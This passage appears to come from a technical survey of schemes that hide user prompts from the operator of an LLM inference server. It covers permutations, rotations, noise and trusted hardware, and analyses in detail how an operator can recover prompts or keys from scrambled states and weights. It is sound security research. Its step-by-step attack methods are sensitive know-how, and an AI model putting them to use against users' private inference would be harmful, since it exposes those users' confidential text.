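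For rotations, "uniformly" means according to the Haar distribution, which favours no direction. The group of all invertible matrices has no uniform distribution, so the proof does not cover keys that can stretch vectors without limit.

The operator thus learns only that X belongs to a particular set of tables that keys in G can turn into one another. For rotations, the Gram matrix XXᵀ contains exactly this information. Suppose XXᵀ = X′X′ᵀ. For any row c of n numbers, |cX|² = cXXᵀcᵀ, so cX and cX′ have the same length. Sending cX to cX′ therefore preserves lengths, and any such map extends to a rotation of the whole space. Hence X′ = XQ for some orthogonal Q. For feature permutations, the operator learns X's columns but not their order.

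The restriction to a single table matters because, if the client uses one key for two prompts, the operator can stack the two tables and compute inner products between tokens of different prompts. The operator can do the same with the states of different layers, which all share the key of the residual stream.

### The invariants

| Secret transform | What the server can still compute |
|---|---|
| Feature permutation, a new one for each token | Each token's values in sorted order |
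| Feature permutation, the same for all tokens | The columns of X in an unknown order |
| Rotation | The Gram matrix, and so all lengths, distances and angles |
| Rotation that LayerNorm allows | The Gram matrix, and each token's mean up to one shared sign |
| Token permutation | Every token's state, in an unknown order |
| Permutation of an MLP's hidden units | The value of every hidden unit, in an unknown order |
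| Vocabulary permutation | Which positions hold the same token |
| Any exact feature key | Each head's attention scores, with the heads in an unknown order |

With RoPE, an exact key acts on each pair of query features separately, so it preserves each pair's contribution to the score as well as the score itself. For a head size of 128, the operator can see the 64 contributions that add up to each score.

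Attention scores alone can reveal much of the original text. *CENTAUR* tested three reconstruction attacks on unprotected scores and compared the recovered text with the original using ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap that is 100% for identical texts. The strongest attack reached 100% on BERT-large and 97% on GPT-2-large. CENTAUR therefore computes the scores with cryptography, whereas STIP leaves them to the server.

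### A vocabulary of three tokens

Suppose a model has two features and three tokens, with public embeddings (3, 4), (1, 2) and (0, 2). The client scrambles a one-token prompt by swapping the features, and the server receives (4, 3). Sorting these values gives (3, 4), which matches only the first token.

A rotation hides a token vector's individual values but not its length. With Q = [0.6 0.8; −0.8 0.6], the three tokens become (−1.4, 4.8), (−1, 2) and (−1.6, 1.2). Their lengths are still 5, 2.24 and 2, and because these all differ, an operator who has never seen Q can use them to identify every token.

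Real vocabularies have this weakness too. Yukhimchuk and colleagues find that the token embeddings in their models have distinct lengths, so matching lengths against a public table recovers nearly 100% of tokens. For permutations, *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* reports that no two embeddings have the same sorted values in the Gemma, Llama and Mistral models it examined.

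Collisions would give the client limited protection, because inner products with other tokens can distinguish the colliding ones. If the third token were replaced with (2, 1), it would have the same length and sorted values as (1, 2), so the operator could not tell the two apart in a one-token prompt. But if the prompt also contains (3, 4), the inner product with that token is 11 for (1, 2) and 10 for (2, 1), and neither a rotation nor a shared permutation changes it. A separate permutation for each token would hide this difference, but then the server could no longer apply one set of weights to all the rows.

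An operator who identifies enough tokens can also recover the key. In the example with Q, the operator knows that (0, 2) became (−1.6, 1.2), so the second row of Q is (−0.8, 0.6). The operator also knows that (3, 4) became (−1.4, 4.8). Subtracting four times the second row from this and dividing by 3 gives the first row, (0.6, 0.8). In general, d tokens with linearly independent embeddings determine a d × d rotation, while a single token determines a permutation if its values are all different.

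### Adding the weights

The proof that a fresh key hides everything except the invariants assumed that the operator sees only states, but in scrambled inference the operator also has the conjugated weights. *Unextractable Protocol Models* notes that if Q is uniformly random, every rotation is equally likely to be the key for someone who sees only the transformed weight QᵀW. This holds for someone who knows nothing else about W, but an operator who has the original W because the model is public can solve for Q.

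An inner key on the other side of W does not prevent this. Every matrix has a singular value decomposition W = CΣDᵀ, where C and D have perpendicular columns of length 1 and Σ is diagonal. If the client uploads QᵀWR, with R also orthogonal, then

QᵀWR = (QᵀC)Σ(RᵀD)ᵀ.

The singular values in Σ are unchanged, so the operator can check which public matrix an uploaded one came from. If the singular values are all different and nonzero, the operator can also compute QᵀC up to the sign of each column. C is public, so this gives the key up to d unknown signs.

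For example, let W = [2 0; 0 1], take the same Q as above and let R swap the two columns. The server gets

QᵀWR = [−0.8 1.2; 0.6 1.6].

Its singular values are 2 and 1, and the matching columns of QᵀC are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), up to sign. These are the rows of Q, and R does not affect them.

A second public matrix V settles the signs. Let C̃ be the version of QᵀC that the operator computed and E the diagonal matrix of unknown signs, so C̃ = QᵀCE. If Ṽ is the uploaded version of V, then

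C̃ᵀ(ṼṼᵀ)C̃ = E(CᵀVVᵀC)E.

The operator can compute the left side and CᵀVVᵀC. Comparing the signs of their entries shows which columns have the same sign in E. This leaves only Q and −Q as candidates, and the operator can try both on a scrambled token.

The calculation relies on R being orthogonal, but the inner keys of attention can be any invertible matrices. For those, the operator multiplies the query and key weights together. If A is the inner key,

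(QᵀW_QA)(QᵀW_KA⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = Qᵀ(W_QW_Kᵀ)Q.

The inner key cancels in these products, and summing them over all heads also removes any secret order of the heads, because a sum does not depend on order. If M is the sum for the original weights, the operator has QᵀMQ. Adding its transpose gives the symmetric matrix Qᵀ(M + Mᵀ)Q, whose eigenvectors reveal Q up to signs in the same way. Yukhimchuk and colleagues point out that this product lets an attacker combine evidence from every block, even though each block has its own inner key.

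Permutations are even easier to recover. Secretly reordering a matrix's rows and columns doesn't change which values each row contains, so the operator can sort the values in each row and match them to the sorted rows of the public matrix.

Knowing the model exactly leaves only two possible matrices for a rotation with more than eight million free parameters. The states alone would reveal only their Gram matrix.

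### Private models

STIP assumes that the original weights are secret, so the operator cannot compare them with the scrambled weights. But the operator still has a working model that accepts scrambled states, and needs only a list of scrambled embeddings to test guesses about the prompt.

If the model uses one table for both the embedding and the output layer, the columns of the uploaded output layer are the embeddings of all the tokens under the secret feature permutation, in an unknown order. If the two tables differ, the operator can collect scrambled embeddings from many users' requests. *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* describes both routes. The operator then has a substitution cipher, and can work out which token each embedding stands for by counting frequencies.

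Withholding the weights is not always enough either. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) considers an attacker who sees a linear layer's shuffled inputs and outputs but not its weights. The attacker puts the shuffled vectors into a consistent order, then solves for the weight matrix W. If the inputs are Xπ and the outputs are XWπ′, the solution is πᵀWπ′, a shuffled copy of W. Solving for a layer with 4,096 inputs requires at least 4,096 input-output pairs. As with STIP's uploaded weights, the stolen layers still work together despite being shuffled.

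### The argument from key size

Arguments for the security of permutation schemes often rely on the number of possible keys. *CENTAUR* argues that larger permutations give more privacy, and cites the tiny chance of guessing the right one among the 1,280! permutations of 1,280 features. *STIP* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an expanded account of the scheme from 2023, likewise calls the chance of guessing one permutation out of d! negligible. Yi and colleagues note that KV-Cloak also cites the number of permutations as a barrier.

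These counts are correct, but the attacker wants the text, not the key. Suppose the operator sees a scrambled state y. Let p(v) be the probability that the operator gave to token v beforehand, and k(v) the number of permutations that turn v's embedding into y. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of v is proportional to

p(v) · k(v)/d!.

The factor d! is the same for every token, so it cancels. If only one token has the same sorted values as y, then k(v) is zero for all the others and the operator is certain which token it is. This holds with two features or 4,096, and more features make the attack more reliable because two tokens are less likely to have the same sorted values.

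The time the search takes also depends on the size of the vocabulary, not the number of keys. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so the operator has to sort 50,257 lists and compare them with y. Similarly, a simple substitution cipher has 26! keys, about 4 × 10²⁶, but people solve such ciphers as newspaper puzzles.

A state with 1,000 features has about 10²⁵⁶⁷ orderings, far too many to check one by one. *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference* (Pal, Choi and colleagues) nevertheless presents an attack on permuted states that takes only minutes.

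### Distance correlation

Yuan and colleagues also offer a statistical argument. They cite a theorem about distance correlation, a measure of how strongly two random quantities depend on each other. On average over random matrices A and permutations π, the distance correlation between x and xAπ is no greater than the one between x and a single random weighted sum of x's entries. They conclude that an attacker can infer very little about x. In their measurements, the value for permuted embeddings fell from 0.14 with 128 features to 0.017 with 8,192. (The formula they print is one minus the ordinary correlation coefficient, which is a different quantity.)

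But a single weighted sum can be enough to identify a token. In the three-token vocabulary, adding each token's two features gives three different sums: 7, 3 and 2. *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* proves a general version. If two states have 4,096 features each and the weights are drawn from a standard normal distribution, the two weighted sums have at least a 32% chance of differing by 1/64 or more of the total absolute difference between the states.

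The same paper constructs two pairs of random variables. In the first pair, one variable determines the other to within a chosen error. In the second pair it does not, even though the distance correlation is higher. A low distance correlation therefore does not imply that reconstruction is hard. The theorem also considers each token separately and ignores attention, which the paper's attack exploits.

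### Permuted states in real models

*Hidden No More* (Thomas et al., ICML 2025) is the main test of permuted states. The figures below come from the same group's companion paper, *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*.

The attacker is an honest-but-curious server with the model's weights and the permuted hidden states from one layer. Under a causal mask, each state depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so the attacker can recover the prompt one token at a time by running the model on possible next tokens and comparing the results with the observed states. If the features are permuted, the attacker sorts the values in both the computed and observed states before comparing them. With a vocabulary of 256,000, a 50-token prompt requires at most 12.8 million comparisons. Using a language model to choose which tokens to try first reduces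 the average to about 100 per token. Decoding a prompt typically took about two minutes.

The researchers tested Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens, at six different layers. They counted a prompt as recovered only if every token was right:

- Without any permutation, the attack recovered 100% of prompts from Gemma and at least 99.7% from Llama.
- Shuffling the tokens made almost no difference.
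- With a separate feature permutation for each token, recovery stayed above 99% in the earlier layers and was slightly lower in the later ones.
- With both kinds of permutation at once, the attack recovered 99.0–99.9% of prompts from Gemma and 97.6–98.9% from Llama.

The feature permutations in this test hid more than STIP's permutation does. STIP applies the same feature permutation to every token, so the inner products between tokens stay visible along with each token's sorted values. The attack succeeded using only the sorted values.

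*CENTAUR* had reported much more reassuring results. Its three reconstruction attacks on permuted intermediate results recovered only 0.4% to 6.4% on average. Those attacks failed, but the permuted results could still have contained the information. The companion paper concludes that its own attack breaks CENTAUR, STIP and PermLLM.

These experiments did not include rotations, which make sorting the features useless. But rotating the stream does not protect the inside of an MLP. In an exact scheme with GeLU or SiLU, the server has the values that enter the activation in permuted order, so an operator with the original weights could sort and compare those values instead. The operator could also compare attention scores, again without a key.

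### Private fine-tuning

ConjFormer's main defense is that the client fine-tunes the public model before uploading it, so the operator doesn't have the exact weights. Yukhimchuk and colleagues report that this removes the match between token lengths and that, after enough fine-tuning, their attempts to align the weights recover tokens at a rate close to chance.

Fine-tuning hurts the simplest attack because, when two singular values are close together, a small change to the matrix can rotate the corresponding columns of C by a large angle. An attacker can partly compensate by fitting one rotation to many matrices at once, so it matters how far the weights move. Yukhimchuk and colleagues chose a high learning rate to move them further.

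If fine-tuning changes a public model only slightly, an attacker can sometimes estimate the fine-tuned weights from their disguised form. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) attacks ArrowCloak, a scheme that disguises fine-tuned weights by reordering and rescaling their columns and adding multiples of a secret vector v. Each disguised column has the form pw + qv, where w is the fine-tuned column and p and q are scalars. After finding the order of the columns and the direction of v, the attacker substitutes the corresponding public column, which is close to w, and estimates p and q by least squares. Subtracting qv from the disguised column and dividing by p then gives an estimate of w, including what fine-tuning changed.

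Fine-tuning also leaves a repeated pattern visible as long as the weights stay fixed. Yukhimchuk and colleagues note that a token on its own produces a characteristic attention score in every head and layer, whatever the key. In the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, these scores form a fingerprint of 144 numbers. Because of the causal mask, the first token of every prompt attends only to itself, so the operator can collect fingerprints from ordinary traffic and look for the most frequent ones. A little more fine-tuning changes the fingerprints, and the operator has to start again.

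### Fresh keys

Yuan and colleagues recommend changing the permutations periodically, or even using each set only once, because a single token known to the operator (a known plaintext) can reveal the whole permutation. Rotations are harder to recover this way because, as Yi and colleagues point out, one known pair of vectors cannot determine a general orthogonal matrix. Their attack on KV-Cloak still works because RoPE limits the key to a much simpler form.

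A new key does nothing about the invariants, which are the same under every key. It does prevent the operator from comparing prompts directly, but only if the operator cannot convert one key to the other. The uploaded weights usually make the conversion possible. Suppose the client uploads the same private matrix W twice, first with the outer key Q₁ and then with Q₂, and new inner rotations each time. Multiplying each upload by its own transpose removes the inner rotations and leaves S₁ = Q₁ᵀWWᵀQ₁ and S₂ = Q₂ᵀWWᵀQ₂. With T = Q₁ᵀQ₂,

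S₂ = TᵀS₁T.

The operator can compute T from the eigenvectors of S₁ and S₂, using a second matrix to determine the signs, as before. Multiplying by T converts any state under the first key to the second, up to an overall sign. The operator needs neither the keys nor public weights to do this. Fresh keys therefore keep sessions separate only if the client also changes the weights enough to prevent the match.

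Uploading a new copy of the model for every prompt would be impractical. In a commercial trial of STIP with a 70-billion-parameter model, Yuan and colleagues kept ten transformed versions and processed more than 100 million tokens in three months. If the keys stayed the same, each covered about ten million tokens on average. Yuan and colleagues report no privacy incidents, but this is weak evidence of privacy because users would not notice an operator analysing recorded states.

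### Added noise

Noise drops the requirement of exactness. *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* tested several disturbances on Gemma. The table gives the ROUGE-L score of the recovered prompts at the weakest of the six layers, where 1 means identical, and the model's score on LiveBench, a broad test of ability, relative to the original:

| Disturbance | No permutation | Tokens shuffled | Features shuffled | LiveBench |
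|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 101.4% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 5.8% |
| A random embedding before the prompt | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 102.9% |
| 8-bit quantization | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 97.6% |
| 4-bit quantization | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 92.2% |

The researchers added the noise to the input embeddings. The scores slightly above 100% are within the benchmark's normal variation.

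The drop from 0.93 to 0.07 when the tokens are shuffled probably happened because the search broke down, since a shuffle hides only the tokens' order and the causal mask reveals that again. The search accepts the first candidate that seems close enough, and one wrong match can spoil every later step. A more careful search might do much better, so combining a little noise with a permutation may be less effective than it looks here, although it has no measurable downside. According to the companion paper, low scores are necessary for security but not sufficient, and *Hidden No More* reports that the attack remains effective against various defences based on noise.

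### Dividing the tokens among machines

Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, who developed these attacks, prefer to split the computation among several servers. *Cascade* divides the rows of X among machines so that none sees the whole prompt. Additional machines compute the attention between the different sets of rows, and the results combine into the exact output.

A machine that lacks some rows has to guess all the tokens in a gap at once. With a vocabulary of 256,000, guessing five tokens at once takes up to about 10²⁷ runs of the model. Trained attacks that fill in the missing words also did poorly, with a ROUGE-L score of 0.22 at the first layer when the tokens were in clusters of eight, divided among eight sets.

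On BERT-base, a run with eight sets on 18 machines took 0.74 seconds, compared with 0.09 seconds for the unprotected model and 34 seconds for Puma, a cryptographic system. This protection has no formal proof, and it depends on the machines' operators not pooling what they see. If they did, they would have every row of X, with no permutation applied.

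## Changing the model, accepting error or using trusted hardware

An exact scheme hides at most a rotation if the server runs every step of an RMSNorm model by itself. Three schemes from 2026 each relax a different requirement. ConjFormer changes the model so that it works with more keys, AloePri accepts small errors, and GELO runs the nonlinear steps on trusted hardware.

### ConjFormer: one gain for all features

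ConjFormer, published in June 2026 by Yukhimchuk and colleagues, replaces every normalization layer with an RMSNorm that has a single gain for the whole state, so the layer commutes with every rotation. This change removes LayerNorm's mean subtraction, per-coordinate gains and offsets from GPT-2, but only the per-coordinate gains from Llama.

The client draws one rotation U for the residual stream and three further keys for each block b. O_b and R_b contain a separate rotation for each attention head, and P_b is a permutation of the MLP's hidden units:

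| Part of the block | Uploaded weights |
|---|---|
| Queries and attention keys | UᵀW_QO_b and UᵀW_KO_b |
| Values | UᵀW_VR_b |
| Attention output | R_bᵀW_OU |
| MLP | UᵀW₁P_b and P_bᵀW₂U |

To measure the cost of the new normalization, the researchers trained standard and modified models from scratch on web text for 100,000 steps. Perplexity rose by at most 2%:

| Model | Increase | Standard | ConjFormer |
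|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.26% | 15.36 | 15.40 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.13% | 15.63 | 15.65 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.83% | 15.75 | 15.88 |
| GPT-2 Small | 1.97% | 19.77 | 20.16 |

They also converted existing models by replacing the normalization layers, setting each new gain to the average scale of the old layer, and training on abstracts from PubMed, a medical database. The models regained their original perplexity within 2,000 steps, or about 16 million tokens.

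Folding the gains and converting LayerNorm to RMSNorm would have made all this unnecessary, because the resulting model already works under every rotation, with no retraining and no loss. AloePri folds its gains. The client could still fine-tune the model privately and fold the gains afterwards. Folding wouldn't help an attacker, because the attacker can already fold the public gains. Retraining the gains is useful only where there are no weights to fold them into, as in models that normalize queries and attention keys just before RoPE.

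### ConjFormer's dependence on private fine-tuning

If the model is public, the operator could work out the rotation from the uploaded weights. The client therefore fine-tunes the model first and keeps the new embedding table private. Yukhimchuk and colleagues fine-tuned on PubMed abstracts for five epochs at a deliberately high learning rate of 0.001, more than three times their peak rate for pretraining. The modified models' perplexity on PubMed ended within 1% of the standard models'. Such aggressive training can damage a model's other abilities, which they did not measure.

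They then tried to recover tokens. Against models without a key, the attacker looked for the nearest rows of the public embedding table. Against ConjFormer, the attacker first estimated U from the weights and then made the same comparison. The stronger of two such attacks multiplied each block's query and key weights together, which cancels O_b, and used gradient descent to fit one rotation to all the blocks. The table shows how often the right token was among the attacker's first 10 or 100 guesses:

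| Model | No key, 10 guesses | With keys, 10 guesses | With keys, 100 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 35.8% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 39.3% | 1.0% | 5.5% |
| GPT-2 Large | 38.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.8% | 1.3% | 2.0% |

Much of this protection comes from fine-tuning. The models in the first column had no key, but the attacker still missed most tokens because fine-tuning had moved the private embeddings so far from the public ones. An attacker who found U exactly would miss about as many tokens with this method.

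With the keys, the attack still did better than blind guessing. A hundred random guesses from GPT-2's vocabulary would include the right token 0.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the attack on GPT-2 Medium. (Each run used only 128 tokens, so these percentages are rough.)

Both weight attacks used only the query and key weights, so a stronger attack could use the others too. The operator has UᵀW₁P_b, and multiplying it by its own transpose cancels P_b and leaves UᵀW₁W₁ᵀU. The product of the value and output weights likewise cancels R_b. ConjFormer also keeps the heads in their public order, so the operator can compute a separate query-key product for each head. In the smallest GPT-2, that gives 144 products instead of 12. Gradient descent can get stuck on a poor solution, so its failure doesn't prove that a better one can't be found.

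Fine-tuning also doesn't hide the properties that a rotation preserves, including which tokens are repeated. Yukhimchuk and colleagues concede that reusing a key may allow stronger attacks than theirs.

### AloePri: wide keys and fixed noise

AloePri, which Lin and colleagues at ByteDance and Nanjing University published in March 2026, produces approximate answers. The client relabels its tokens with a secret vocabulary permutation Π, and the server runs the whole model, including the embedding step. Wide keys protect the weights and hidden states. By default, these keys add 256 columns to the residual stream, and their main block B is a random rotation plus 0.3 times a random Gaussian matrix.

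The wide keys alone cannot protect Π. Any key P cancels against any inverse key R, and this helps the operator as well as the model. The operator can multiply the uploaded embedding table by an uploaded gate matrix:

(ΠW_embdP)(RW_gateZ) = ΠW_embdW_gateZ.

Here Z is the permutation of the hidden units. The result is a public product with its rows and columns reordered, so the operator can find Π by sorting and matching the rows.

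The client therefore adds random noise to the embedding table and output head before applying the keys. At the default setting, the noise in the embedding table has the same standard deviation as the table's entries. In the output head, the noise has a fifth of the standard deviation of the head's entries. The client draws the noise once, so a given token always gets the same noisy embedding.

A model can tolerate so much noise because it has thousands of features. If the embeddings were random vectors with 5,120 features, a noisy embedding would have a cosine of about 0.71 with its original and usually between -0.03 and 0.03 with any other token's embedding. The model can still tell the tokens apart, but the noise disturbs the sorted values that the matching attack relies on. On Qwen2.5-14B, the attack recovered about 14% of tokens, and over 30% when the noise was halved.

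### AloePri's correction to normalization

The wide keys cause a second error because the server normalizes xP instead of x. AloePri multiplies the result by a constant κ, the average of |xP|/|x|.

Suppose the key turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁, x₂, x₁), and the model's only possible states are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their ratios are 1.41 and 1, so κ is 1.21. If we ignore the change in the number of columns, the first state is 15% too short and the second is 21% too long.

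The printed formula for κ leaves out the number of columns. The server averages the squares of d + 2h entries instead of d, so κ should be the ratio of the two root mean squares rather than the ratio of the two lengths. With 5,120 features and 256 extra columns, the printed κ would make every normalized state about 2.5% too long.

In a real model the ratio varies much less than in the toy example. For 5,120 features, the construction of B implies that it multiplies the length of a typical state by 1.044, give or take 0.4%. It also changes the cosine between two typical states by only about 0.005. (This ignores the extra columns, but if they varied much in size from state to state, κ would stop working.)

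The small variation helps accuracy but weakens secrecy. A key that almost preserves lengths and angles is close to a scaled rotation, so the operator still sees an approximate Gram matrix. AloePri's protection therefore comes mainly from the noise and the relabelling.

### AloePri's results

On DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, AloePri lost at most 3.5% of the original score on any benchmark, and the matching attack recovered 4.80% of tokens. Lin and colleagues highlight this result, but other models did worse on one measure or the other:

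| Model | Largest loss on five benchmarks (points) | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 14B | 2.4 | 12.4% |
| R1-Distill 32B | 2.4 | 10.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 3.1 | 25.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.4 | 19.6% |
| Llama 3 8B (half the embedding noise) | 5.6 | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-MoE 30B | 7.3 | 5.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 2.9 | 4.8% |

The attack recovered less than 3% of names, addresses and other personal details on every model. AloePri also did far better than older methods that alter only the text. On Qwen2.5-14B, SANTEXT, which randomly replaces sensitive words, left 63% of tokens readable and cut the score on the MMLU exam questions from 82 to 51, while the score with AloePri was 81.

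Three attacks on the internal states of Qwen2.5-14B recovered nothing. At least one of these failures is weak evidence of security, because the attack searched for the nearest public embeddings without first trying to remove the key.

A more serious test would compare the geometry of the scrambled embedding table with that of the public one. The operator might know what some of the relabelled tokens stand for, perhaps because every request begins with the same instructions. The operator could then take the inner products of each remaining scrambled embedding with the known ones and look for similar values in the public table. None of the seven attacks that Lin and colleagues tested does this, and no later attack on AloePri appears to have been published.

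The relabelling also preserves token frequencies. Lin and colleagues simulated an attacker who ranked tokens by frequency and matched them to a reference text. When the reference came from the same medical dataset as the client's text, the right token was among the first ten guesses 3.2% of the time and among the first hundred 16.5% of the time. With a general Chinese corpus, the figures were 0.14% and 1.0%. This attack ignores which tokens occur together, so one that used that information might recover more. Changing the relabelling means transforming the model again, which took about three minutes for a model with 14 billion parameters and eight hours for DeepSeek. In normal use, AloePri took 19.6 milliseconds per token on DeepSeek, compared with 19.1 for the original model.

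Lin and colleagues also prove a form of differential privacy, but the guarantee is far too weak to matter. Differential privacy limits how well an observer can distinguish two possible inputs. A budget ε sets the limit, and values much above 10 usually mean little protection. For a client who only relabels tokens, the theorem gives a budget of (m − 1)ε₂, where m is the vocabulary size and ε₂ depends on the largest singular values of the embedding table and output head relative to the noise. At the default noise level, ε₂ is at least about 10m, because the largest squared singular value is at least m times the average squared entry. For 100,000 tokens, the budget is therefore at least about 10¹¹.

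The client can also replace some tokens at random before relabelling them, and this replacement has its own budget. By the theorem, AloePri's combined budget is strictly smaller than the replacement's budget alone, but if the latter is 3, the improvement is at most about 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

### GELO: mixing tokens around trusted hardware

GELO (Belikov and Fedotov, March 2026) relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware whose memory the machine's operator should not be able to read. It is meant for a data centre with a few graphics cards that have a TEE and many ordinary ones. The TEE runs most of the model and sends only the large matrix multiplications in attention to the ordinary cards.

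Let H be the table of n token states that enter such a multiplication. The TEE draws a random invertible n × n matrix A and sends AH. The ordinary card multiplies this by the public weights W, and the TEE removes the mixing:

A⁻¹((AH)W) = HW.

A acts on the left and W on the right, so the weights don't have to change. The TEE can therefore draw a new A for every batch without uploading anything. It also removes A before each softmax, normalization or activation, so A doesn't have to commute with any of them.

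An orthogonal A is convenient because its inverse is its transpose, but it leaks information. The operator can multiply the mixed table by its own transpose, which gives

(AH)ᵀ(AH) = HᵀAᵀAH = HᵀH.

For example, let H = [3 4; 1 2] and A = [0.6 0.8; −0.8 0.6]. The operator receives AH = [2.6 4; −1.8 −2]. Multiplying either H or AH on the left by its own transpose gives [10 14; 14 20].

HᵀH shows how the features vary together across the batch, and therefore in which directions the states mostly lie. It doesn't identify the tokens by itself. Belikov and Fedotov examined ten million states from the tenth layer of LLaMA2-7b and estimated that they effectively occupy about 123 of the 4,096 dimensions, so an attacker could search a much smaller space.

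They propose two remedies:

- **A general invertible A.** The operator then gets HᵀAᵀAH, where AᵀA is unknown. The TEE has to invert A for every batch, and a badly chosen A amplifies rounding errors.
- **Shield rows.** The TEE keeps an orthogonal A but adds a few secret random rows S to the batch. The operator gets HᵀH + SᵀS and cannot separate the two terms.

The reported attacks mainly test the shield rows. In one experiment, 5% of the rows were shields, and the attacker used blind source separation, a family of methods for separating mixed signals such as overlapping voices. When the shields were about as long as ordinary states, the best 5% of recovered states had cosines of at least 0.97 with the originals in batches of 256 or more. When the shields were ten times as long, the minimum cosine for the best 5% fell below 0.28.

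Belikov and Fedotov also trained transformers to attack the mixed tables. One tried to pick out the source texts from a list of candidates, where chance was 6.25%. With weak shields, it assigned 82% of the probability to the right texts. In the most protective setting, this fell to 7% when LLaMA2 represented the candidates, but only to 54% with a Qwen model. A second attack tried to recover individual states, where chance was about 6.5%. It reached 41% on batches of four texts with 64 tokens each, even with shields five times as long as ordinary states, but stayed near chance when the batch combined many short texts. A user whose long prompt fills most of a batch therefore gets less protection.

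### A test that survives the mixing

An operator with the public model doesn't need to undo the mixing, as all these attacks try to do. Each row of AH is a weighted sum of rows of H, and because A is invertible, each row of H is also a weighted sum of rows of AH. The rows of H and AH therefore have the same span, the set of all vectors that such sums can produce, for any invertible A.

Suppose H = [1 0 2; 0 1 1]. In both rows, the third entry equals twice the first plus the second. If A = [2 1; 1 1], the operator receives AH = [2 1 5; 1 1 3], whose rows follow the same rule. The operator can use this rule to test guesses about the batch. The state (1, 0, 2) could be in the batch because it follows the rule, but (1, 0, 1) can't be because its third entry would have to be 2.

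With 256 rows, the span has at most 256 dimensions in a space of 4,096, so a wrong guess should rarely fall inside it. The operator could run the public model on possible next tokens, as Thomas and colleagues do in their attack, and keep the token whose state lies in the span. If the batch contains several users' prompts, the operator would find several beginnings and could follow each one.

Neither remedy prevents this, because a general A gives the same span as an orthogonal one, and shield rows enlarge the span without removing the true states from it. Keeping the first few layers inside the TEE, as GELO does, doesn't help either, because the operator can compute those layers for each guess. Rounding makes the test less precise, but any rounding that moved the true states far from the span would also prevent the TEE from recovering accurate results.

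Belikov and Fedotov did not try this attack, so its success rate is unknown. They argue that H cannot be identified because AH = (AR⁻¹)(RH) for every invertible R, which makes RH an equally good candidate. But usually no text would make the model produce the table RH.

The TEE could defeat the test by mixing at least 4,096 independent rows, which span the whole space. But by then the method no longer saves the TEE any work. If the outsourced weight matrices have p columns in total, outsourcing spares the TEE dp multiplications per token. Mixing costs it nd per token and unmixing costs np, so the TEE saves work only if

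n < dp/(d + p),

which is always less than d. For the query, key and value projections of LLaMA2-7b, the limit is 3,072 rows. This count assumes ordinary dense matrices, and a faster kind of mixing could raise the limit.

### What GELO costs

GELO's measured running times are also discouraging. In a test with 512 tokens, the outsourced multiplication took 0.44 milliseconds. Drawing A, mixing and unmixing together took 2.8 milliseconds, and copying the data took another 14. A trusted card as fast as the ordinary one would have finished sooner by doing the multiplication itself. The TEE could draw A in advance, but mixing and unmixing alone took 0.47 milliseconds, which is still longer than the multiplication. Belikov and Fedotov report an overhead of 20–30% for most batch sizes, but this is relative to sending the same data unmixed.

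Their complete prototype processed 669 tokens per second, compared with 3,679 when the model ran locally. They attribute the gap to unoptimized data transfer, which better engineering could reduce. The possible gain is limited, though, because the attention projections make up only about a third of the multiplications in LLaMA2-7b for short prompts, and the TEE still does the rest.

### Permutations combined with cryptography

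PermLLM and CENTAUR, both from 2024, combine permutations with cryptography instead of trusted hardware. As Belikov and Fedotov describe PermLLM, the user and the server jointly compute the linear layers on secret shares, which are random-looking pieces that reveal nothing on their own. The user then computes the nonlinear steps on shuffled values, which avoids the slowest part of the cryptography. Every linear layer still needs communication over the network.

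If only the user sees the shuffled values, as in this description of PermLLM, the attack by Thomas and colleagues reveals only a prompt the user already knows. In CENTAUR, the server sees the permuted states, so the attack exposes the user's text.

### Comparing the three schemes

| | ConjFormer | AloePri | GELO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up | Standard normalization | Exact answers | A fully untrusted server |
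| Hides the text with | A rotation and private fine-tuning | Relabelled tokens, wide keys and noise | A new mixture of tokens for each batch |
| Loss of quality | Perplexity up 0.1–2.0% in pretraining | Up to 7.3 points on a benchmark | Rounding error only |
| Main cost | The client fine-tunes the model and handles every token | The client transforms and uploads a model | Trusted hardware and heavy data transfer |
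| Best reported token recovery | 1.3% in ten guesses | 2.6–25.1%, depending on the model | Near chance to 41%, depending on the batch |
| Still visible | Gram matrix, attention scores, repeated tokens | Token frequencies, approximate Gram matrix | Span of the token states |

The recovery rates can't be compared because each team chose its own attacks and measures. AloePri is the easiest to deploy, since its server runs standard software at nearly full speed and its client only translates tokens. GELO requires the least work from the client, which can send ordinary text to the TEE, but it depends on the hardware manufacturer's promises.

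GELO is also the only one of the three that can change its key easily. ConjFormer and AloePri build their keys into the uploaded weights, so the operator can collect evidence about the key for as long as a client uses the same copy. In their attack on KV-Cloak, Yi and colleagues found that replacing the secrets reduced token recovery from 100% to 0.4% for an attacker using the old estimates. Recovery returned to 100% once the attacker repeated the calibration.

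A client could also combine ConjFormer's private fine-tuning with AloePri's relabelling and noise, since both schemes require the client to prepare its own copy of the model. Fine-tuning would make AloePri's weights harder to match to public ones, so the client could perhaps add less noise and lose less accuracy. But the operator could still count how often each relabelled token appears.
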